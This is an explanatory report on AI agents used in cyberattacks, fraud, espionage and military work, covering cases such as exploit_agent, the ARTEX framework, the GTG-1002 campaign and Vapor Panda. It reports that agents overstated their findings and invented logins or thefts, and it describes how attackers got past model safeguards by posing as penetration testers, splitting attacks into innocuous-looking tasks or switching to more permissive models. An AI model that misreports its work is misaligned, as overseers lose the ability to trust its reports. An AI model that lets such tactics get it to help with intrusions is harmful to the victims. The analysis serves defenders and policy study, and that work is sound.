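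The May report also describes a group of criminals who planned a mass attack using a software flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. Google is highly confident that an AI model helped them find and exploit the flaw. Google alerted the maker, and this may have prevented the attack. AI helped to prepare the attack, but people were apparently going to carry it out themselves.

Another case, which CyberInsider dates to the second quarter of 2026, took less than six hours. An attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it as a base. From there, AI agents planned, built and ran a campaign that collected thousands of login details belonging to others. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the agents managed the search for vulnerable systems and solved problems without manual intervention. Google said the attacker was financially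 motivated but did not disclose who it was. The number of stolen logins is a poor guide to the eventual losses, because logins are worth money only if someone uses or sells them.

In November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack in which AI carried out every stage of the intrusion without human involvement. They had found the system, which they named exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how the system combined several agents with a mixture of leading models and models that the attackers hosted themselves. The system waited for makers of widely used software to release security updates, then attacked computers that had not yet installed them. Stolen data on the server suggested that it had attacked French websites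 in media, entertainment and education.

Google calls the attackers Russian-speaking because the code contained comments in Russian. This is weak evidence, since the comments don't show where the attackers live or whom they work for, and Google named no group or state. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google also didn't disclose how many organisations the system had broken into. Google found that some of the attack programs that AI writes don't work. The stolen data suggest that exploit_agent had some success, but its success rate is unknown.

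### One goal, many targets

Exploit_agent seems to have been its operator's own system, but anyone can download similar software. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls such programs agentic offensive frameworks and defines them as frameworks that use agents, driven by language models, to automate stages of a cyberattack. CISA names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. ARTEX and several others started as tools for penetration testing, in which an organisation has people attack its own systems to find weaknesses before a criminal does.

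This kind of framework is a harness for attacking computers. A person sets a goal, a planner divides it into steps, and agents carry out the steps against many targets in parallel, much as a coding agent hands parts of a job to sub-agents.

Criminals can make up for much of an agent's unreliability by attacking many targets at once. If an agent breaks into only 1% of the organisations it attacks, its chance of getting into at least one of *n* organisations is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 63% for 100 organisations and over 99% for 500. One failed step can ruin a long task, but a criminal needs only one of many attacks to succeed. A criminal can therefore profit from an agent that fails almost every time, as long as each failure uses little more than computing time.

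The targets are not independent of each other, although the formula treats them as if they were. Many organisations run the same software, so one weakness can expose hundreds of them and one update can protect them all. Failed attempts can also alert defenders, and Google found that these tools tend to leave recognisable traces. But these effects don't change the average number of successes much, and a criminal who doesn't care about being discovered can move on to the next target.

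Frameworks also reduce the skill an attacker needs. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Canadian officials have dealt with incidents in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target.

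### ARTEX after its withdrawal

A developer who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX as free, open-source software in July 2026. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that the FBI traced malicious use back to at least August. Hackers working for governments also use it (see the next section).

After reports of attacks on South Korean banks, Autumn-27 removed ARTEX from GitHub on October 8 and announced that it would become closed-source. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) quotes a statement in which the developer denied any connection with the attacks and called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent".

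By then many people had copies. An English translation appeared on GitHub on the same day, and by November 24 users had copied that version alone more than 6,900 times. Researchers can recognise ARTEX's control panel, or console, when it is open to the internet, and the security company Intezer used this to count installations between June 1 and November 24. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that Intezer found 8,427 exposed consoles, 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after October 8.

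In early November, Check Point counted 1,608 live consoles (*Inside ARTEX*, 2026) and the internet-scanning company Censys counted 1,465 (Lake, *ARTEX*, 2026). The similar figures suggest that such counts are roughly right. Intezer counted about 4,200 in the last week of its data, so the number of live consoles probably more than doubled in under three weeks, though the companies' methods may differ.

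Researchers and penetration testers also run ARTEX, so a console doesn't necessarily belong to a criminal. Some of the growth must come from people who read about ARTEX in the news and wanted to try it. The median console stayed reachable for only eight days. Intezer also counted by internet address, so an installation that moved to another server counts twice. A careful attacker would hide the console, though, and outside counts would miss it.

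The figures show that ARTEX's creator could no longer stop the spread, but they don't prove that the withdrawal caused it. ARTEX was becoming famous at the time and would probably have spread anyway. Cox spoke to two people who host copies and have refused to take them down. One, who goes by Racem, argued that deleting one copy would remove the maintained version and its fixes but not the capability. The other, Jiwoo Jung, the chief technology officer of a marketing company, received a request from someone whose service had been attacked. Jung replied that the project would stay up, pointed to its rule that users must have authorisation, and suggested working with the police.

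Racem is right that removing a single copy would achieve little, but every host can make the same argument, and together the hosts keep the tool working and easy to find. Fixes to the tool help attackers as much as testers. A better argument for hosting it is that penetration testers have relied on open-source attack tools for decades, and defenders need to study the tools criminals use.

### Inside ten operators' consoles

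*How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) summarises what Check Point's researchers found on ten ARTEX consoles whose owners had accidentally left the full databases open. The researchers could read both the operators' instructions and the agents' records. The operators wanted to steal cryptocurrency, game accounts and the digital certificates used to verify software, or to knock gambling websites offline. Most were looking for money wherever they could find it and had no particular organisation in mind.

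After setting a goal, operators did little except check progress, ask whether the agents had got into a target yet and occasionally change the priorities. In one campaign against cryptocurrency services, the operator entered 292 goals and gave no further prompts. The agents produced 400,791 messages, nearly 1,400 per goal, and reported 230 findings. Reading all the messages at ten seconds each would take a person about 28 working weeks of 40 hours.

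Across the ten consoles, agents found and exploited serious weaknesses, and in one case compromised a supplier on their own initiative to reach its customers. But the cryptocurrency campaign earned the operator nothing. The agents sometimes mistook a successful response from a website's software for proof that they had stolen money. Unlike a coding agent with tests to run, they had no good check on their work, and the operator evidently hadn't noticed or corrected the mistake.

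This is strong evidence about the agents' autonomy but weaker evidence about profit. The ten operators left their own databases open, so they are probably less competent than average, and better ones may earn a lot. Even a campaign that makes no money can do serious damage, because its victims have to find out what the agents changed or copied and then repair their systems.

### What officials have counted

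Government agencies in several countries have warned about such attacks, but few have published numbers. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) uses "super intelligence" for what most people call "artificial intelligence". Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that an executive order requires the term, so its use doesn't indicate how capable the systems are. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) covers the Swiss, Italian and British warnings, and Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives figures for Japan.

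| Authority | What it reported | Number of attacks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, United States | Incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators | "Numerous" |
| FBI, United States | Campaigns worldwide since at least October 2026 | Not given |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain | "A marked rise" since September, with some services knocked offline | Not given |
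| National Cyber Security Centre, Switzerland | The country's first confirmed attacks with AI agents | Five, of which four succeeded |
| CSIRT Italia, Italy | Agents that broke into a large number of systems within a few hours | Not given |
| Privacy regulator, Japan | 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October | Not given separately |

A CISA spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies had suffered breaches, and CISA's alert doesn't distinguish attempts from successful break-ins. The FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests.

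Four of the five attacks reported in Switzerland succeeded, but the overall success rate is probably lower, because companies reported voluntarily and are far more likely to notice and report an attack that worked. Three of the five attacks were against critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption. The Swiss agency's first notice, two days earlier, had said that the agents got in every time. Neither the notice nor the agency director's later interview explains the change.

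The largest increase appears to be in Japan, where the regulator received 830 reports in 16 days. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven a day in the spring, when it received under 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total includes every kind of unauthorised access. Companies that help victims recover told Reuters at the end of November that they had handled between 30% and 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. These figures also cover all attacks, and the rise is much smaller than Japan's.

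Investigators often can't be sure that an agent was involved. They usually have to infer it from the attacker's behaviour, such as how quickly the attacker adjusts after a failed attempt, but ordinary automated programs can be fast too. Not every intrusion by an agent is a crime, since developers' own agents have entered outside systems during tests, as a later section describes. The official evidence leaves little doubt that agents now break into real organisations in many countries, but it can't show what share of cybercrime they account for.

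### Do people still direct the attacks?

Google's finding that exploit_agent worked with no human in the loop appears to conflict with the FBI's warning three weeks later. The Hacker News takes the warning to mean that the tools automate the steps of an intrusion while human attackers still direct them. It adds that people chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the campaigns documented so far. The FBI's own phrase is "largely automated cyberattacks".

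Both descriptions can be accurate. Google was describing a single system, while the FBI was describing campaigns by many attackers. They also set different thresholds for human involvement. Somebody had to build exploit_agent, give it access to language models and presumably point it at French websites, but nobody needed to approve anything after that. The ARTEX operator also chose the targets, at least in broad terms, and did hardly anything after entering 292 goals. Both operators were observers on the five-role scale described earlier.

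People still decide what kind of thing to steal and usually whom to steal it from, but agents increasingly decide the rest. Some of these criminals no longer approve every step, contrary to the prediction that people would keep doing so. They had less reason to than other users, because most of the harm from an agent's mistakes falls on the victims.

CISA says the frameworks have changed the speed and scale of attacks, but not attackers' methods or the weaknesses they exploit. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, agrees that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues". Exceptions include the previously unknown weakness in Google's May report. Google also counted 22 cases in August 2026 in which attackers exploited a weakness before the software's maker knew about it, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. It isn't clear how many of these weaknesses were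 found with the help of AI.

If the methods are the same, the old defences should still work. Britain's NCSC believes that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). This is encouraging only for organisations that act quickly. Installing a security update within a week may have been good enough when attackers needed longer than that to exploit the weakness it fixes, but an automated system like exploit_agent can start work as soon as the update comes out.

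Defenders, like users of coding agents, must choose which actions to automate and which to leave for a person to approve. If an attacker can go from choosing a target to controlling its cloud systems in under three hours, a security team that waits for someone to read an alert in the morning will be too late. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI therefore recommends containing attacks automatically but having a person approve payments. This division seems sensible because a company can quickly reconnect a computer that it cut off by mistake, but may never recover a payment to a criminal.

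### Payments and scams

In India, criminals have used such attacks to make companies' systems pay them. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, warned in November 2026 of unauthorised payments at financial companies and at firms that handle government-linked payments. The attackers had altered business records and let the ordinary payment process run, so no alarm went off. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) adds that the country's cybercrime centre described the transactions as "multi-crore". A crore is ten million rupees, or somewhat over $100,000. CERT-In gave no total and did not attribute these payments to anyone, although earlier that month it had linked a wave of AI-driven attacks on financial firms to a group called Crafty Falcon.

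These cases show that human sign-off is not enough by itself, because a person who checks a payment against a record the attacker has altered will approve it in good faith. The check has to use something the attacker couldn't reach, such as a phone call to a known number.

CERT-In calls the payment attacks "AI-assisted", which could mean that agents did nearly everything or that someone used a chatbot to write code. It also found that in one financially motivated break-in campaign, agents cut the time between entry and final impact from days to a few hours. The next section covers the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, which the FBI blamed on North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026).

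Much of what people call AI fraud involves no agent. A scammer who clones a relative's voice or has a model write a love letter still chooses the victim, sends the message and collects the money. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 users a month that used several AI models, including Claude, to write convincing messages for romance scams. The scammers who used it were operators on the five-role scale, because the scams depended on their continued work. The AI made them more fluent and probably let each of them deceive more people.

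Experiments show that an AI system can take over more of the process. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a program that researched people online and then wrote each of them a personal email. Of the participants who received these emails, 54% clicked on the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic phishing email. When a person checked and improved the AI's work, the rate was 56%. With 101 participants and about 25 in each group, that difference is too small to show that the human check helped.

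In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested agents that spoke to a victim and operated real websites, for instance to transfer money from a bank account. The agents completed 36% of the scams, at an average cost of 75 cents per success. The researchers played the victims themselves and readily cooperated, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could persuade a suspicious person.

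Both experiments used models from 2024, and current ones are much better. Even so, the official warnings of autumn 2026 are about break-ins, not agents that find, persuade and rob people by themselves. Scammers may have less to gain from full autonomy, because the victim has to believe the story and one odd reply can ruin weeks of work. Or such scams may be harder to detect, since victims rarely know whether a person or a program wrote the messages.

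### Why open-weight models matter

Anthropic could cut off the 2025 extortionist by closing the accounts. Developers can't do this with an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They can't see what people do with it on their own computers, and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

The ten open ARTEX consoles mostly used Chinese models, most often from the DeepSeek Flash family, and only three were set up to use American ones. The researchers saw a model's safeguards interfere only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Anthropic's model stopped helping, and the operator continued the attack with more permissive Chinese models. DeepSeek publishes the parameters of its main models, though people can also use them through its online service, where the company could in principle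 refuse a customer.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking skill by six to seven months. If the length of hacking tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured on its mostly software tasks, the best open-weight models can handle tasks between a quarter and a third as long as the best closed models can. The lag also means that a closed model's hacking abilities become available to everyone about half a year later. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step practice attack described earlier. If the lag applies to that model, open-weight models would have reached a similar level in October or November.

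Developers can use the interval to let defenders find and fix weaknesses before criminals get equally good tools. Half a year is enough to fix a single program, but many organisations leave known weaknesses open for longer.

The lag matters less for the attacks that officials describe. Exploiting known weaknesses doesn't require the most capable model, and the operators Check Point observed mostly chose a cheap one. If a weaker model breaks into 1% of its targets and a better one into 3%, an attacker with the weaker model can break into as many organisations by attacking three times as many. A stronger model helps more with finding unknown weaknesses or getting into a well-defended network, where there may be only one target and a failed attempt can expose the attacker.

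Criminals can also get access to closed models. Google found that they steal access to paid AI services and resell it. Some also break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI systems there at the owner's expense. Victims have faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day and up to $1 million in total. When criminals use a stolen account, their requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. The developer may have to judge from the requests alone whether the customer is testing its own network or a thief is attacking someone else's.

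## What do state hackers and intelligence services do with agents?

In September 2025, Anthropic found that some of its customers were using Claude to break into other people's networks. They had told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

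### Who did what in the 2025 campaign

The hackers built a harness around Claude Code that divided each attack into small jobs for sub-agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The hackers chose the targets and were approvers on the five-role scale, since the agents needed their approval before moving from exploring a network to attacking it, before using stolen logins to go deeper, and before taking data out.

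The hackers didn't spend long on approvals. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agents worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. In another, the agents spent two to six hours searching and sorting a victim's database, and the person spent five to 20 minutes. In both cases the person accounted for at most a seventh of the working time, so dropping the approvals would have saved little time. A state's hackers may also have more reason than a criminal to keep a person in charge, since an attack on the wrong foreign ministry can cause a diplomatic crisis.

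The agents made mistakes that someone had to catch. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A year later, the agents in the ARTEX cryptocurrency campaign similarly reported thefts that hadn't happened.

Several security researchers thought the evidence was thin. Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as server addresses that other defenders can search for in their own records. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more cooperation from these models than everyone else did. LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies to get open models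 regulated out of existence. Anthropic first said the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The complaint about evidence is fair, because nobody outside Anthropic can check the 80% to 90% figure, and the report doesn't define what it is a percentage of. If Anthropic mostly counted requests, the AI's share would be high almost automatically, because an agent makes many small requests where a person makes a few large decisions. The report also gives no grounds for the link to the Chinese state. But Tentler's doubt that agents could do such work looks much weaker after autumn 2026, when other companies found agents running on other models doing it.

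### Storm-0940

One of these companies was Microsoft, which found a group it calls Storm-0940 using ARTEX, the attack framework that criminals also use. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that the group had used it against hundreds of organisations since at least September. The group's best-known victim is ConnectWise, which sells software for managing companies' computers. ConnectWise's backup service had standing permission to enter its customers' Microsoft accounts, so the hackers could reach all of those accounts by taking over that one service.

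The agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, Microsoft's term for each organisation's separate area of its cloud. Microsoft didn't disclose how many customers the group had compromised, and said that even a successful sign-in doesn't prove the group took any data. ConnectWise shut down several services and began restoring them in phases a few days later.

Microsoft also reported up to 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. That speed is weak evidence of agency, because an ordinary script can guess passwords just as quickly, and it isn't evidence of skill either. In the four days before the ConnectWise attack, the group made more than 151,000 failed attempts on 327 accounts at eight organisations. The effort failed, and nearly 98% of the responses said the account was locked, as Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*.

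The agents' actions after getting in are better evidence. In some customers' systems, they explored, set up lasting access and changed which accounts had special privileges. In several cases, the group went from choosing a target to controlling privileged accounts in under three hours. Most of its attempts failed, but Greig quotes Microsoft as finding lasting privileged access at "many organizations".

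### Vapor Panda

About a week later, the security company CrowdStrike described another large campaign in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The group behind it combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial language model. In the 11 days from October 17, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, a European country's presidency and prime minister's office, telecommunications companies, and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear technology.

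Press accounts differ widely on how many of these attacks succeeded. *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports nine confirmed by CrowdStrike, in which the group broke in and planted malware. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) gives about 140, based on CrowdStrike's statement that roughly 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed signs that gave it "moderate confidence" of a break-in.

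Nine is the safer figure for serious intrusions, and 140 is an estimate of all the organisations the group got into. The estimate could be too high if it relies on the agents' own records, because agents tend to overstate their successes. CrowdStrike recovered some of these records from a server that the hackers had left exposed at times. Even nine is a lot for 11 days, especially when the victims include the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries.

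Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. In a single intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Most of this was probably repetition, because a harness resends the history with every call. If the average call contained 100,000 tokens, that would be 14,000 calls, and a supervisor who spent ten seconds on each would need about 39 hours to review the intrusion.

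A person still steered the agents, and more closely than the operator of the cryptocurrency campaign did. The Hacker News describes someone who ran many break-ins at once and stepped in to tell the agents what to obtain next. Spies have good reason to supervise agents closely, because a thief who fails can move on to another victim, but a spy who wants a particular ministry's files can't, and a clumsy attempt may alert the ministry.

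ARTEX is a surprising choice for such work because it is easy to notice. By default it doesn't hide its activity, according to Greig's *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (2026). Vapor Panda may have decided that quick access to many governments was worth the risk of discovery. CrowdStrike thinks that agents let a small team pursue more targets and that the group's mission hasn't changed.

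### How firmly is each case tied to a government?

Reporters have called all these groups "state" hackers, but the companies that track them use more varied terms. Microsoft names established groups after weather, with "Typhoon" for China and "Sleet" for North Korea. It uses "Storm" for groups it is still identifying, so the name Storm-0940 indicates some uncertainty. Yet Microsoft uses "nation-state" in the title of *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). Microsoft linked the ConnectWise attack to the group by matching internet addresses that ConnectWise had published with addresses from its own investigations. This match does not establish whether the group works for the Chinese government.

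CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda "China-based", which describes where its members are. China's intelligence services use many private contractors, so a group can work for the state without belonging to it. The targets suggest a government customer, since few criminals could make money from a foreign ministry's internal documents. But in the accounts that Bot Mutiny examined for *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), no government or victim had confirmed CrowdStrike's findings.

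The case with the weakest link to a state is an attack on American spy agencies. Hackers entered a system that the CIA and at least two other agencies use to analyse public information. According to *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times, people familiar with the matter believed that the hackers had used ARTEX, and that this was one of the signs pointing to China. It is a poor sign because, although a Chinese engineer wrote ARTEX, thousands of people around the world had copied it by then.

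| Case | Who made the link | Wording | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign | Anthropic | Chinese state-sponsored | None in its report |
| ConnectWise attack | Microsoft | China state-aligned | Internet addresses that match the group's |
| Campaign against 200 organisations | CrowdStrike | China-based | Overlap with a known group, choice of targets |
| US spy agencies' system | Unnamed people familiar with the matter | China suspected | Use of ARTEX and other, unspecified signs |

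China routinely denies such accusations. Its foreign ministry also denied any knowledge of the ARTEX attacks on South Korean banks, although nobody listed in the table had blamed the Chinese state for them.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the framework, including Salt Typhoon, which US agencies blame for breaking into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. The number of groups is hard to establish, though, because each security company uses its own names for them, and two names may refer to some of the same people.

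### North Korea and the Binance theft

Two of the six groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, are North Korean. Unlike most other states' hackers, North Korea's steal both secrets and money for their government. In late October 2026, hackers took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the Secret Service publicly blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). This attribution is firmer than any in the table because two government agencies made it.

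It is much less clear that agents carried out the theft. Binance said the hackers used fake job interviews and one of the company's internal AI tools, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) adds that the theft involved a tampered software download and that the AI tools helped the hackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets.

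How much AI contributed is therefore open to dispute. The AI tools described in these accounts belonged to Binance, and hackers can stage fake job interviews and tamper with a download without any AI. In February 2025 the FBI blamed TraderTraitor for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. Hackers had compromised a software developer's computer, and the theft can be explained without agents.

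After the Binance theft, the hackers moved the money through thousands of transactions that appeared to be automated. An ordinary program can also do this, so the theft is better evidence of the risk of giving a company's own AI tools wide access than of what North Korea's AI agents can do.

North Koreans have also used AI to get and keep remote jobs at foreign companies, which brings in money for the government. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of these workers seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally without Claude. They used it as an assistant and still had to attend meetings themselves.

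### Who runs the fake accounts?

Most of the state propaganda that AI developers have reported involves only generated text. A person asks a model for a hundred comments and then posts them. To count as an agent, the model would also have to choose what to do next, such as which posts to answer.

The clearest example is a commercial service, described by Anthropic in April 2025, that ran more than 100 fake political personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided whether each persona should comment on, like, share or ignore a given post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing they posted went viral. Anthropic thought the operation resembled the work of states but couldn't confirm that any client was a state. Each decision was very simple, so this agent was much less capable than the ones that attack networks.

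In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian network of 968 accounts on X, which posed mostly as Americans. It said an editor at the state broadcaster RT had led the development of the software behind them, and an officer of Russia's FSB security service had run the operation. The state's involvement is therefore well documented, but the software seems to have assigned each fake person a role and a fixed set of behaviours, which makes it closer to an automation script with a text generator than to an agent.

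In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the government. The documents describe a system that profiles individuals, writes messages to suit them and adapts to their responses. If it works as described, it would meet most of the criteria for an agent. GoLaxy denied running a bot network, and a company's description of its own product is weak evidence of what it can do. Agents for state influence operations probably exist, since the necessary software is much simpler than ARTEX, but nobody has yet documented a case where it is certain both that an agent was used and that a state was behind it.

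### What intelligence services disclose about themselves

Besides hacking and spreading propaganda, intelligence services do a great deal of reading, translating and summarising, and they have announced that they use language models for it. The Associated Press reported in May 2024 that thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA program that summarises public information and answers questions about it. Osiris is a chatbot by this report's definition, because the analyst decides what to do with each answer.

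In June 2025, Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, said the agency had begun to distribute some standard reports that no human had worked on. A White House framework from October 2024 had allowed this only if the reports carried a warning that the analysis was based solely on AI. Filling in a report template doesn't require an agent that pursues a goal, because a fixed program that calls an image-recognition model could do it.

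In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models that it said agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using. It said the models' strengths included intelligence analysis, foreign languages and interpreting cybersecurity data. Commercial agents run on the same kinds of model, so the agencies could easily be running agents too, but Anthropic didn't name the agencies or describe what they had built.

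British services have disclosed less. Richard Moore, then head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, said in 2023 that his staff used AI to augment their judgement, not to replace it. Ken McCallum, head of MI5, the domestic service, said in October 2025 that MI5 was using AI to make its work more effective. He also wanted MI5 to examine future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control, but neither he nor Moore described an agent in use.

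Journalists have reported several projects that the services themselves did not announce:

- Forbes reported in November 2025 that US Cyber Command, which shares a director with the National Security Agency (NSA), had given a start-up called Twenty a contract worth up to $12.6 million. Twenty's job advertisements mentioned AI tools for offensive operations and software for coordinating several agents.
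- The Guardian and two partners reported in March 2025 that Israel's Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, had trained a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. Its officers would be able to ask it about the people they monitor.
- The New York Times reported in December 2023 that China's Ministry of State Security wanted an AI system to compile instant files on people of interest in Beijing's embassy district.

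Of these, only Twenty's work clearly involves agents. The evidence is a contract and some job advertisements, which can't show whether anyone has used the agents in an operation.

Outsiders have to infer the rest. Recorded Future, an American security company, studied patents and purchasing records in 2025 and concluded that the Chinese military had very probably adapted both Chinese and foreign language models for intelligence work. A patent may describe something that nobody ever builds. Still, agents are cheap and widely available, and intelligence services have more unread material than almost anyone. At least some of the large services probably use agents for analysis, and those that hack probably use them for hacking too.

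### Why the known cases are mostly Chinese

Nearly all the well-documented operations here are Chinese, and American companies discovered most of them. Microsoft can see attempts to sign in to its cloud, Anthropic can see how customers use Claude, and CrowdStrike can see what happens on its clients' computers. None of these companies has a comparable view of a Chinese ministry's network. The companies also sell their services to Western governments and may be reluctant to expose a Western operation they find.

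Detection doesn't depend entirely on Western companies. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, has also described attacks with agents, though it too linked them to Chinese-speaking or China-linked hackers (Zorz, 2026, *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*). In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin named three alleged NSA employees and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games. Chinese investigators said the attackers appeared to have used AI, but they published little that outsiders could check.

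Noisy operations are also more likely to appear in the public evidence. ARTEX produces bursts of traffic that defenders can recognise, while an agent that made one careful request an hour might go unnoticed for years. CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had seen roughly 45 attacks by agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. Those counts include attacks by criminals as well as states, and some of the rise may come from analysts learning what to look for. The lack of documented American or British attacks with agents is therefore very weak evidence that there haven't been any.

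## What do armed forces let machines decide?

Armed forces disclose more about their AI than intelligence services do. Debates about "military AI" often mix up three different kinds of system. Staff use language models to draft documents and plans. Targeting systems pick out vehicles, buildings or people and propose them to an officer as targets. Some weapons steer themselves into a target after launch, and a few also find the target. Only the staff tools resemble the agents in earlier sections. The targeting systems and weapons are narrower, but their mistakes can kill people.

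### Paperwork and plans

In December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a website where its soldiers, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial language models. It now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used it, and about half a million used it nearly every day, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (2026). Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026), published the same week, gives a higher number. A site can't have more users in one week than it has ever had, so one of the two figures is old or counts something else.

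Users can also build their own agents. Harper reports that they had created 100,000 by the spring. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One page sponsored by the tool's maker, Google, puts the total at more than half a million, which would be about one agent for every three or four users. But these "agents" may be little more than saved instructions and a few attached documents. Nobody has published how many could make three tool calls in a row, the threshold in the AI Agent Index.

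Much of the work that armed forces give to AI is office work. Pentagon officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress, according to Hale's *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026). The model chooses the wording and many of the facts, and a person decides whether to send the report. GenAI.mil has so far run on an unclassified network, but the Pentagon plans to put the same kinds of model on its secret and top-secret networks.

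The Pentagon wants agents to do more than this. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set up seven priority projects, including Enterprise Agents, which is for office work, and Agent Network, which is meant to develop agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. An earlier project, Thunderforge, which the Pentagon gave to Scale AI in March 2025, uses agents to draft plans and test them in simulations for the American commands in Europe and the Pacific. These announcements describe what the military has ordered, some of which may not be working yet.

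Planning software selects the options a commander chooses from, so it has some influence even if a person makes every final decision. If three draft plans all rest on the same mistaken estimate of the enemy's fuel, the commander can't avoid the mistake by choosing carefully among them.

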